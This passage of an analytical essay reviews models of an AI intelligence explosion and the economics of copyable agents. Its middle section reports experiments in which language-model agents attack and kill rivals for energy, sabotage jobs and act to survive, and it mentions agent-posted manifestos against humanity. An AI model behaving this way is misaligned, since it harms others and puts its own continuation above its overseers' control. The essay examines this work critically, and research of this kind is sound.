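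Hanson's long-run scenario is a plateau with very low pay. But he also describes an early crash in wages, when AGIs multiply much faster than factories and railways can. Output would rise during the crash because the extra workers would still add to it, so falling wages wouldn't show that growth was ending.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND compares economic growth in a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI agents can replace them and replicate. In his model, the number of agents is proportional to the stock of compute, and after a takeoff date in the late 2020s it can grow faster still as compute gets cheaper. He ran the model 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions. On average, output grew 5.8% a year in Agent World, doubling in about 12 years, and 2.0% a year in Tool World,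 doubling in about 35. In about 2% of runs, where agents were inefficient and short of compute, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World.

Sytsma's average of twelve years is much longer than Hanson's one month, although both models let machines replace all workers. One difference is how quickly capital can build up. Sytsma's society invests 20 to 30% of its output in capital and 0.3 to 10% in computing hardware, in an economy otherwise calibrated to recent American data, while Hanson assumes factories that can duplicate themselves in weeks. Sytsma's average also depends heavily on how many agents a given amount of compute can support, the most important factor in his results. He varied this number a thousandfold and calls the range highly speculative.

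The runs in which agents made up more than 90% of researchers differed greatly from the average. By 2045, growth in these runs was at least 25 percentage points a year faster than in Tool World. Before that, productivity growth had fallen below its starting rate, reaching a low around 2040, because ideas were becoming harder to find faster than new agents could make up for it. It recovered once there were enough agents. Someone measuring productivity in 2040 might have mistaken the slowdown for the start of a plateau, just before the fastest growth in the model. However, the model has no explicit limit on electricity, even though some runs contain billions of agents.

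### From ems to AI agents

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving well before other kinds of human-level AI. In a talk about the book, he said that experienced AI researchers typically thought their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries away. Language models have advanced faster than that forecast implied, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

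Much of the economics of copying applies to language models anyway. A company's spending on each copy of a model matches Hanson's formula: chips and electricity, plus a share of the training bill, plus a margin. The agent doesn't earn a wage. Instead, the price the company can charge for its work falls towards running cost, but only if there is real competition. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep its price up, and a company with a clearly better model than its rivals could do the same.

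The motives carry over less well to AI agents. Ems would inherit a human concern with rank, while an AI agent has at most what it picked up from human writing and training. But clan advertising doesn't depend on that concern. A company that publicises an impressive result from one copy of its model also advertises the other copies, and it will keep paying for such demonstrations as long as they bring in customers.

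AI systems also differ from ems in two ways, one favouring faster growth and the other slower growth. Researchers can redesign AI systems, and the systems may be able to redesign themselves, which brings back the feedback loop that Hanson's assumptions left out. But his monthly doubling needs machines that can replace nearly all workers, including those who dig mines and build power stations, and AI agents that work only on computers can't do that. However cheap their labour became, growth would still be limited by how fast people could do the physical work.

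## Experiments with AI agents competing for scarce resources

Hutter and Hanson had to rely on argument to predict how artificial agents would behave when computing power was scarce. Researchers can now put language models in small simulated worlds, ration the resources the models need to keep going, and record what they do.

### A grid world with no order to survive

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, modelled competition for scarce resources on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs gather food. Their agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reproducing uses 150, while landing on food adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents see only nearby squares and remember three turns. They can send messages,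 give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

The instructions give these rules without setting a goal or telling agents to survive. But they aren't quite neutral, because they use the words "die" and "kill", list an agent's parent and descendants, and ask for its "thoughts and feelings", which makes them read like a story about living things. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they used "attack" without "kill".

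When Masumori and Ikegami made food plentiful and disabled attacking and sharing, agents reproduced without any prompting, and the population grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. Most agents reproduced soon after they had the 150 units required, while some saved up more first. The researchers ran this test on only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population cost too much to run.

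Reproducing was also one of only six actions available each turn. An agent that picked at random would reproduce, on average, within about six turns of becoming able to. The run shows that the model could feed itself and would use an available option, but it does not show a drive to multiply. Every child ran on the same model with the same instructions, so there was almost no variation for selection to act on.

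A harsher test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

They don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for sharing fit six trials per condition. So 83.3% almost certainly means five trials out of six, and the table gives the results in that form.

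| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six trials are too few to show much about the extra sentence's effect on GPT-4o. If it had none, a gap as large as five against one would still occur about 8% of the time. The difference between GPT-4o and the Claude models is much harder to explain by chance. But 24 trials without an attack don't establish that the Claude models never attack, since a true attack rate of 12% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

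### Imitation or a drive

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop reflects genuine survival instincts, which fade when the model treats the situation as a game, but imitation explains the drop at least as well. Human writing contains many accounts of starving people turning on each other and many of friendly games, and one sentence can be enough to switch a model from imitating one to imitating the other. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human text and leave open whether it reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

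A lasting drive should persist when the wording changes and carry over to other tasks. In another of the study's tests, agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always tried to get it. In a second version, the instructions warned that the route crossed poison and that an agent stepping on it would die soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of those trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

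Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that attacked equally often under both prompts, yet it walked into the poison whenever its task required it to. GPT-4o avoided the poison but mostly stopped attacking when told it was "playing a game". Neither model consistently behaved as though it valued survival. Avoiding the poison is also weak evidence of valuing survival, because an agent that cared only about the treasure might avoid it too, if it expected to die before reaching the treasure.

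AI agents may compete simply because they copy human rivalry in situations that resemble it. But if so, whoever writes their instructions could strongly influence whether they compete.

### Agents that pay for what they write

Energy on Masumori and Ikegami's grid has no connection with the compute that the agents use. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, linked the two. Their agents pay for every token, or fragment of text, that they generate:

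energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of weights)

In Hansen and colleagues' experiment, agents earn energy by answering exam questions and shut down when their energy reaches zero. Each question is worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on its difficulty. Unlike Masumori and Ikegami, Hansen and colleagues tell their agents to stay active. They use five small open models, most of them newer than those in the grid world. Other recent work still uses older models. For example, *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a survival game that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

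When each agent had the goal of maximising its own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in all five runs. The largest, Qwen3.5-9B, lasted about five rounds and gained only 38 units of energy for every 100 it used. Its higher energy use per token was only part of the reason. When Hansen and colleagues deducted the same amount of energy per token from every model, Qwen3.5-9B still used nearly three times as many tokens as the model that used the fewest. At that equal rate, all five models survived, and Qwen3.5-9B gained roughly the most energy per round.

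Selection on running cost can therefore remove the agent that earns the most, if its extra earnings don't cover the cost of its extra compute. This fits the forecast of many cheap agents competing on small savings. But the result depends on the prices, and the larger models might have won if the hardest questions had paid ten times as much.

The agents rarely tried to harm each other. In one version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in total. Sabotage brought the saboteur no energy, so this is a weaker test of aggression than one in which attackers gain energy.

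When the agents were instead told to maximise the group's total energy, the smaller models gave energy to revive the larger ones, sometimes until the smaller models shut down. None of the five then earned as much energy as it spent, so the agents' attempts to help the group left it with less energy.

### Too many agents for the available places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, studied competition for places instead of food. He had seven agents decide in each round whether to try to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. The resource had room for between one and six agents, and they didn't know how many. If everyone who tried could fit, those who tried scored a point and those who held back lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed.

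Each agent used a very small language model to forecast demand from the numbers in recent rounds. From this, Johnson's software calculated f, the model's probability that there would be room. The agent also had a disposition d, between 0 and 1, which set how far it followed the forecast:

probability of trying = d·f + (1 − d)(1 − f)

If f is 80%, an agent with d = 1 tries 80% of the time, and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite and tries 20% of the time.

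Johnson varied whether the agents ran on different models (which he calls "nature"), whether they adjusted their dispositions in response to results ("nurture"), whether they could sense each other and form groups ("culture"), and how many places there were ("scarcity").

Johnson's simplest agents flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity, so with two places for seven agents, each tried to get a place two-sevenths of the time. A short calculation shows that they overload the resource in 26% to 36% of rounds, whatever the capacity. The overload rate varied far more for the diverse, learning agents. With one place, those that could form groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, but when places were plentiful, overload fell almost to zero. The two kinds of population did equally well when there were places for about half the agents. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15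 agents.

The difference comes from agents making the same choice at the same time. Johnson's grouped agents usually settled into two opposed groups of three and one loner. Three agents that move together overload a resource with two places but fit into one with four. Without groups, even more agents could move together, so grouping reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when there were two places. It made overload slightly worse when places were plentiful.

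Johnson also reports that some agents benefit greatly from scarcity. When there was only one place, grouped agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds. But an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource, and the resource was overloaded in all but 8.5% of rounds. At least nine-tenths of these wins must therefore have come from staying away from the resource rather than capturing it.

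"Intelligence" in the paper's title mostly means a mixture of models and a rule for adjusting one number. The models themselves never learn. The comparison also favours the simple agents, because Johnson gave their coins the right odds from the start. However, he cites a companion experiment with Dhwanil Mori in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and did worse than smaller models.

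If agents owned by rival companies had to share compute without coordination, this kind of collective failure could waste a lot of it. A company that runs agents in its own data centre can avoid most of that waste by having a scheduler assign the chips.

### Evidence of status-seeking

Emilio Barkett's *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models defer to rank. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated film reviews, saw each other's ratings and then revised their own. When one copy was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. In a pilot that gave only credentials, such as a doctorate and long experience, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. Barkett concludes that the models were following instructions about whose opinion counted. He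 adds that they had almost certainly seen the classic human experiments in their training data. The experiment did not test whether models seek rank.

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) used a points game in which eight models faced choices such as five points for themselves and seven for a rival, or four for themselves and one for the rival. The second option gives the model one point fewer but puts it three points ahead of its rival instead of two behind. Llama 4 Maverick gave up points to hold its rival back, while Grok 3 mini mostly maximised its own score. However, the instructions described the game as an evaluation and stated whether each model was ahead or behind, so a model could reasonably have concluded that its task was to win.

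The largest body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote. Agents collect "karma", a score for the approval they receive. A hierarchy appeared almost at once. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that over the first twelve days the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. A coefficient of 0 means every account has the same amount, and 1 means one account has everything.

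Agents can receive unequal attention without trying to get it. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoltNet* that agents do respond to social rewards. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% among agents with little karma. But an agent that keeps posting after a success also has more chances to collect karma, so the causation could run the other way. Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents strayed further from their stated personas after their most upvoted post. However, on 9 February, 96% of all posts were formulaic messages for minting a crypto token, and agents that joined in would have strayed from their personas with or without upvotes.

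In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found almost no connection between karma and what agents did on Moltbook. The account with the most karma had written four posts. A typical agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every half hour and works through it. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made upvoting a step in the checklist, which would be surprising if the community cared about votes.

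The studies disagree about whether agents with more karma have more followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001, and *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.43. Even the higher correlation would leave more than four-fifths of the variation in followers unexplained.

People were also behind much of the activity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals and that human intervention makes the timing irregular. By this test, 15% of agents looked autonomous and 55% human-influenced. The second figure may be too high, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, even though a quarter of these agents' actions were less than a second apart, which is too fast for a person. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted worldwide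 attention, including a new religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Some of the status-seeking on Moltbook probably reflected the owners' real desire for attention.

### Societies as a route to an explosion

Evans and colleagues see Moltbook as an "embryonic" glimpse of something much larger. They argue that intelligence has always grown through societies. Primate intelligence increased with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on what others had discovered, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy those accounts helped to run. Language models, trained on the written record, would continue the sequence. An agent with a hard problem could start copies of itself, give them parts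 of the work, and let them start further copies.

On this view, many interacting agents could lead to an intelligence explosion. The argument is a good reason not to assume that an explosion needs one dominant machine, but we can infer much less from it about speed. The earlier transitions took thousands of years or longer, and Evans and colleagues don't estimate how fast the next would go or how much compute it would need. If one agent starts five copies, and each new copy starts five more, there are 156 agents to run after three rounds. With a fixed stock of chips, copying helps only if the agents together do more valuable work than one agent could with all that compute.

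*The Energy Society* gives a small example of the trade-off between coordinating and saving energy. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion before each round, competing agents chose the same job about 21 times per run instead of 13 and attempted fewer hard questions. But they also saved energy, and Qwen3.5-9B lasted three times as long.

Moltbook shows little sign of knowledge building up. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never returned to the discussions they had started, and 86% of discussions had no replies to replies. Evans and colleagues could answer that a forum with no shared task is a poor test, and that agents need institutions with defined roles, as people have in courts and markets. Johnson's overloaded charging points support the argument that agents need rules.

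None of these experiments could have produced an intelligence explosion or directly tested whether scarcity leads to a plateau. The agents couldn't retrain their models, design better successors or obtain more compute, so their underlying capability could not grow however hard they competed. A direct test would give agents a fixed budget of compute, let them spend some of it on improving their own software, and measure whether each improvement took more or less time than the one before. In *The Energy Society*, for instance, an agent might spend 1,000 units of energy on an attempt to rewrite itself to use fewer tokens. If each rewrite saved the energy spent on it sooner than the last, an intelligence explosion could be under way while the agents were still competing for energy.

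## Eth and Davidson's model of an explosion on fixed hardware

The agents in those experiments could not improve their own software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model agents whose only work is to do so. They suppose that AI has taken over every task in AI research and that the stock of chips then stops growing, and they examine whether progress would speed up or fizzle out. Hutter thought an explosion implausible under these conditions but gave no estimate.

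The simplest version of the model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Papers make the software more efficient, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. Suppose two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers, which together write two papers a month. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months. If the one after that needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows because ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

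If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

### Deriving the exponent

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for progress of this kind in 1995:

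dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of research work that one unit of compute can do. R is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ sets the general pace of progress. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time. With λ = 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve software by the same percentage every year. With β above 0, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

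While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R = C · A, where C is the fixed stock of compute, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth law dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β, or in other words when

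r = λ/β > 1

Eth and Davidson define r, the returns to research, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This number equals λ/β in Jones's equation as long as research effort, R, grows at a steady rate. Dividing the equation by the level of software, A, gives the percentage growth of software, δR^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as R^λ. Software then doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI takes over.

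This also changes what Thorstad's example of Moore's law shows. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, so r was around 5. Davidson's estimates of r for hardware are similar, at about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips since 2006, though both may be too high. So r can be well above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find. Chip research couldn't drive an explosion on fixed hardware, though, because its results are new chips.

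### How fast the loop runs

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months it takes to reach a given efficiency if λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 3 months.

| Doublings | Efficiency (start = 1) | β = 0.4 (r = 1.25) | β = 0.5 (r = 1) | β = 0.6 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 22 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 34 | 60 | 125 |
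| 40 | about 1 trillion | 42 | 120 | 627 |

With β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after 45 months. With β = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last. The two cases reach their fifth doubling only four months apart.

Crowding also affects the pace when r stays the same. Eth and Davidson leave it out of their own illustrations, which amounts to setting λ to 1. In one of them r is 3, so if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, each lasting 63% as long as the one before. If λ were 0.5 and r still 3, each doubling would last 79% as long as the one before, so there would still be an explosion, but it would be slower.

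Progress in their example of a fizzle is fast at first. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think roughly matches the yearly gain AI developers now get from software, better chips and higher spending combined. In the second year the gain would be only about fourfold. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore add another year of progress at today's pace to systems that can already do all AI research before the slowdown became obvious.

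The one-month starting point rests on a guess about how much AI labour would be available. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubled about every six months when they wrote. Training a leading model takes so much compute that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years probably many millions. Eth and Davidson expect this workforce to cut the doubling time to a month or two. Cutting it to one month is a sixfold speed-up, which requires 36 times as much research labour if λ = 0.5. That is a modest increase if each copy matches a good human researcher. But the first systems able to do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, and ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

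The equation can also describe competition between companies. Suppose ten rivals each own a tenth of the chips and keep their discoveries secret. Each has a tenth of the labour, so with λ = 0.5 each progresses about a third as fast as one company with all the chips would. Splitting up the chips makes every doubling take about three times as long, but it doesn't prevent an explosion, because the exponent p stays the same.

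### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson take their main estimate from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the number of people publishing in the field. Efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4, with a central estimate of 1.4, which would mean that research effort doubled roughly every thirteen months. The central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs.

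Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upward for two reasons, reaching a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. First, developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by giving them tools, and these gains multiply the gains in training efficiency. Second, better software lets AI do things it couldn't do before, which measures of efficiency don't capture. Eth and Davidson think each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two.

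They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical gains came while researchers had more compute for experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu's test of whether computing power limits AI research bears directly on how large that cut should be. The new range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it. Eth and Davidson still call an explosion "at least decently likely", but add that nobody can be confident either way. Their evidence makes an explosion a serious possibility, but their adjustments are guesses, and are about as large as the gap between a clear explosion and a clear fizzle.

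Eth and Davidson are more confident that r will eventually fall to zero, because they agree with Hutter that fixed hardware limits what software can achieve. An explosion of this kind therefore ends in a plateau. They see no reason for the plateau to lie just above human ability, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. They also expect developers to train the first fully automated researchers with orders of magnitude more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient.

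### Newer measurements of algorithmic progress

Algorithms have probably been improving faster than Eth and Davidson assumed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. To separate algorithms from compute, they used the equation

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that Meta trained at several sizes with the same methods, so only compute differed within a family. They then calculated how fast b had risen among the most capable models. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, so training efficiency doubles every four to five months.

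The yearly gain could be anything from zero to fiftyfold, depending on which family is used to estimate k. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If the sixfold estimate is right, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the rise in frontier capability.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only from more compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that compute remains an important basis for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

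This is good evidence that capability can rise quickly without much larger training runs. It is weaker evidence about r, because r also depends on how much research the gains required. A company could get nearly all its progress from algorithms and still have an r below 1. If it doubled efficiency each year by tripling its research effort, r would be 0.63.

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text after the first and longest stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. An intelligence explosion would produce an acceleration, but so would a jump in compute or better data, and the faster trend had lasted less than a year when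 they wrote. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't reflect better algorithms for that stage.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

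Eth and Davidson's model starts when AI can already do every research task. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough poor ones can replace a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

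*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An AI system that writes better code with the same compute is more efficient, while one that can run a month-long project for the first time is more capable. The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

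Efficiency alone isn't enough because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. How much these tasks slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ = 0, so that extra work can't make up for any shortage, research becomes at most ten times faster, as in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. In either case, growth slows because research can't speed up past the limit while ideas keep getting harder to find.

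Improving AI's capability alone can't set off an explosion on fixed hardware. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough compute to do the work of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do additional tasks, the company can put its compute to better use, but it has to spread the same compute over more tasks. The total can never exceed the work of 2,000 researchers. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce with a fixed upper limit can't sustain exponential growth, let alone accelerate it.

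Tadepalli proves that an explosion requires two separate returns to be above 1:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

As AI technology A improves, the exponent η describes how fast efficiency rises, and μ describes how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. If η is 1, r_E is the same as Eth and Davidson's r. The smaller of the two returns determines whether growth eventually accelerates, so a very high value of one can't compensate for a low value of the other.

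### Why the simulations split almost evenly

Tadepalli estimates r_C from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Since 2023, the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If 10% of the work requires people now, that share falls to 4% after one doubling and to 1.6% after two.

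The result is an r_C of 3.45, well above 1. But the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. AI research includes projects that last months, and if these make up much of the work, AI could take it over more slowly than this.

Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that it grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the number of staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which makes r_E 1.07. The efficiency figure is an average of four measurements that differ widely. The table shows the r_E that each would imply on its own, with Ho and colleagues' estimate added for comparison.

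| What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Implied r_E |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to a given overall capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6× | 2.1 |
| Running a model at a given score on science questions | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| Training a language model to a given performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Training an image-recognition model to a given accuracy | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |

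The compute needed to run a model is the most relevant of these measurements, because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Tadepalli gives it half the weight in his average, although the data come from a few open models over about a year and a half. The other three measurements get a sixth each.

The lowest figure, 1.1×, comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the gains since 2012 came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If the number of chips stops growing, developers lose the part of those gains that came from moving to larger runs. But they keep the benefit at the scale they have already reached, so 1.1× is probably too low for a company that already has a lot of compute. Without that figure, Tadepalli's average would give an r_E of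 about 1.26. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms weaken the case for an explosion but guesses that the effect is small. He thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for growth in their compute to distort the result much. He has no company data to confirm this and asks companies to publish it.

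The growth rate of research effort is equally disputable. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grows by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would raise r_E above 4. Counting the compute used in experiments as part of research effort would lower r_E to 0.8.

Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges that cover most of this evidence. Efficiency returns (r_E) were above 1 in 56% of the runs and capability returns in 85%. Both were above 1 in 49% of the runs, which produced an explosion. The result is close to half mainly because the central estimate of r_E is so near 1 that ordinary measurement error puts it below 1 almost as often as above. In another 37% of runs, AI learned to do new tasks fast enough, but its efficiency didn't improve enough.

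Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges and weights he chose, and above all on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate would fall in the fastest fifth, but it measures efficiency in training models, not in running them. Better data on how fast the efficiency of running models improves would do more to settle the question than better data on all his other inputs together.

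The 49% also includes some explosions that accelerate very slowly. At an r_E of 1.07 with no crowding, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings would take 25 months, compared with 30 under exponential growth. On the other hand, Tadepalli leaves out one way an explosion could be faster. His model counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a cheaper way of doing the same task.

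Both models also leave out the months developers need to train each new system, a delay central to Ord's result on how long each generation takes.

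## Ord's result on the time each generation takes

A new AI model can't help with research until developers have designed and trained it, which can take months. Smooth growth equations like Eth and Davidson's omit this delay, so that every small gain immediately helps researchers produce the next. Ord calls the time one trip round the feedback loop takes the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that the generation time determines whether an explosion can become a singularity in the strict sense.

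Smooth equations work well enough when the steps are short, but steps of several months are much harder to ignore. A microphone picking up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away is an example of short steps. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl gets louder in steps too brief for most people to notice.

### Why large gains can't replace short generations

Suppose developers finish a new AI system every six months, and each system adds the square of its own capability to the next one:

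next A = A + A²

Capability starts at 1, rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and reaches about 11 trillion after three years. The smooth version of this rule, which is the growth law with p = 2, reaches infinity after six months, when capability in the stepped version has only doubled.

The stepped version never reaches infinite capability, because only a limited number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If each generation takes six months, twenty fit into ten years. A rule that grows faster than A² would make the twentieth system more capable, but still finitely so.

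An infinite number of generations can fit into a finite time only if they keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the time the nth generation takes and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if,

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Doing very well on one of these conditions can't make up for failing the other. If generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any number of years, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total is finite, at about 100 years. Capability then reaches infinity within that time even if the gains dwindle as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

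### Solomonoff's example with and without a floor

Ord's main example of a singularity that meets both conditions is the argument that Hutter found most compelling, in which AI researchers keep doubling computing speed and each doubling takes half as long as the last:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

When a generation ends, the time left until the four-year mark equals the time that generation took. The next generation takes half as long, so it always finishes before the mark.

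This simplifies a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In the original, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years while only human computer scientists work on it, and doubles faster as AI enlarges their community. The equations reach infinity after 4.6 to 21.5 years, depending on how much people spend on AI researchers. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations stop being valid near that point, but he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within about 11 years.

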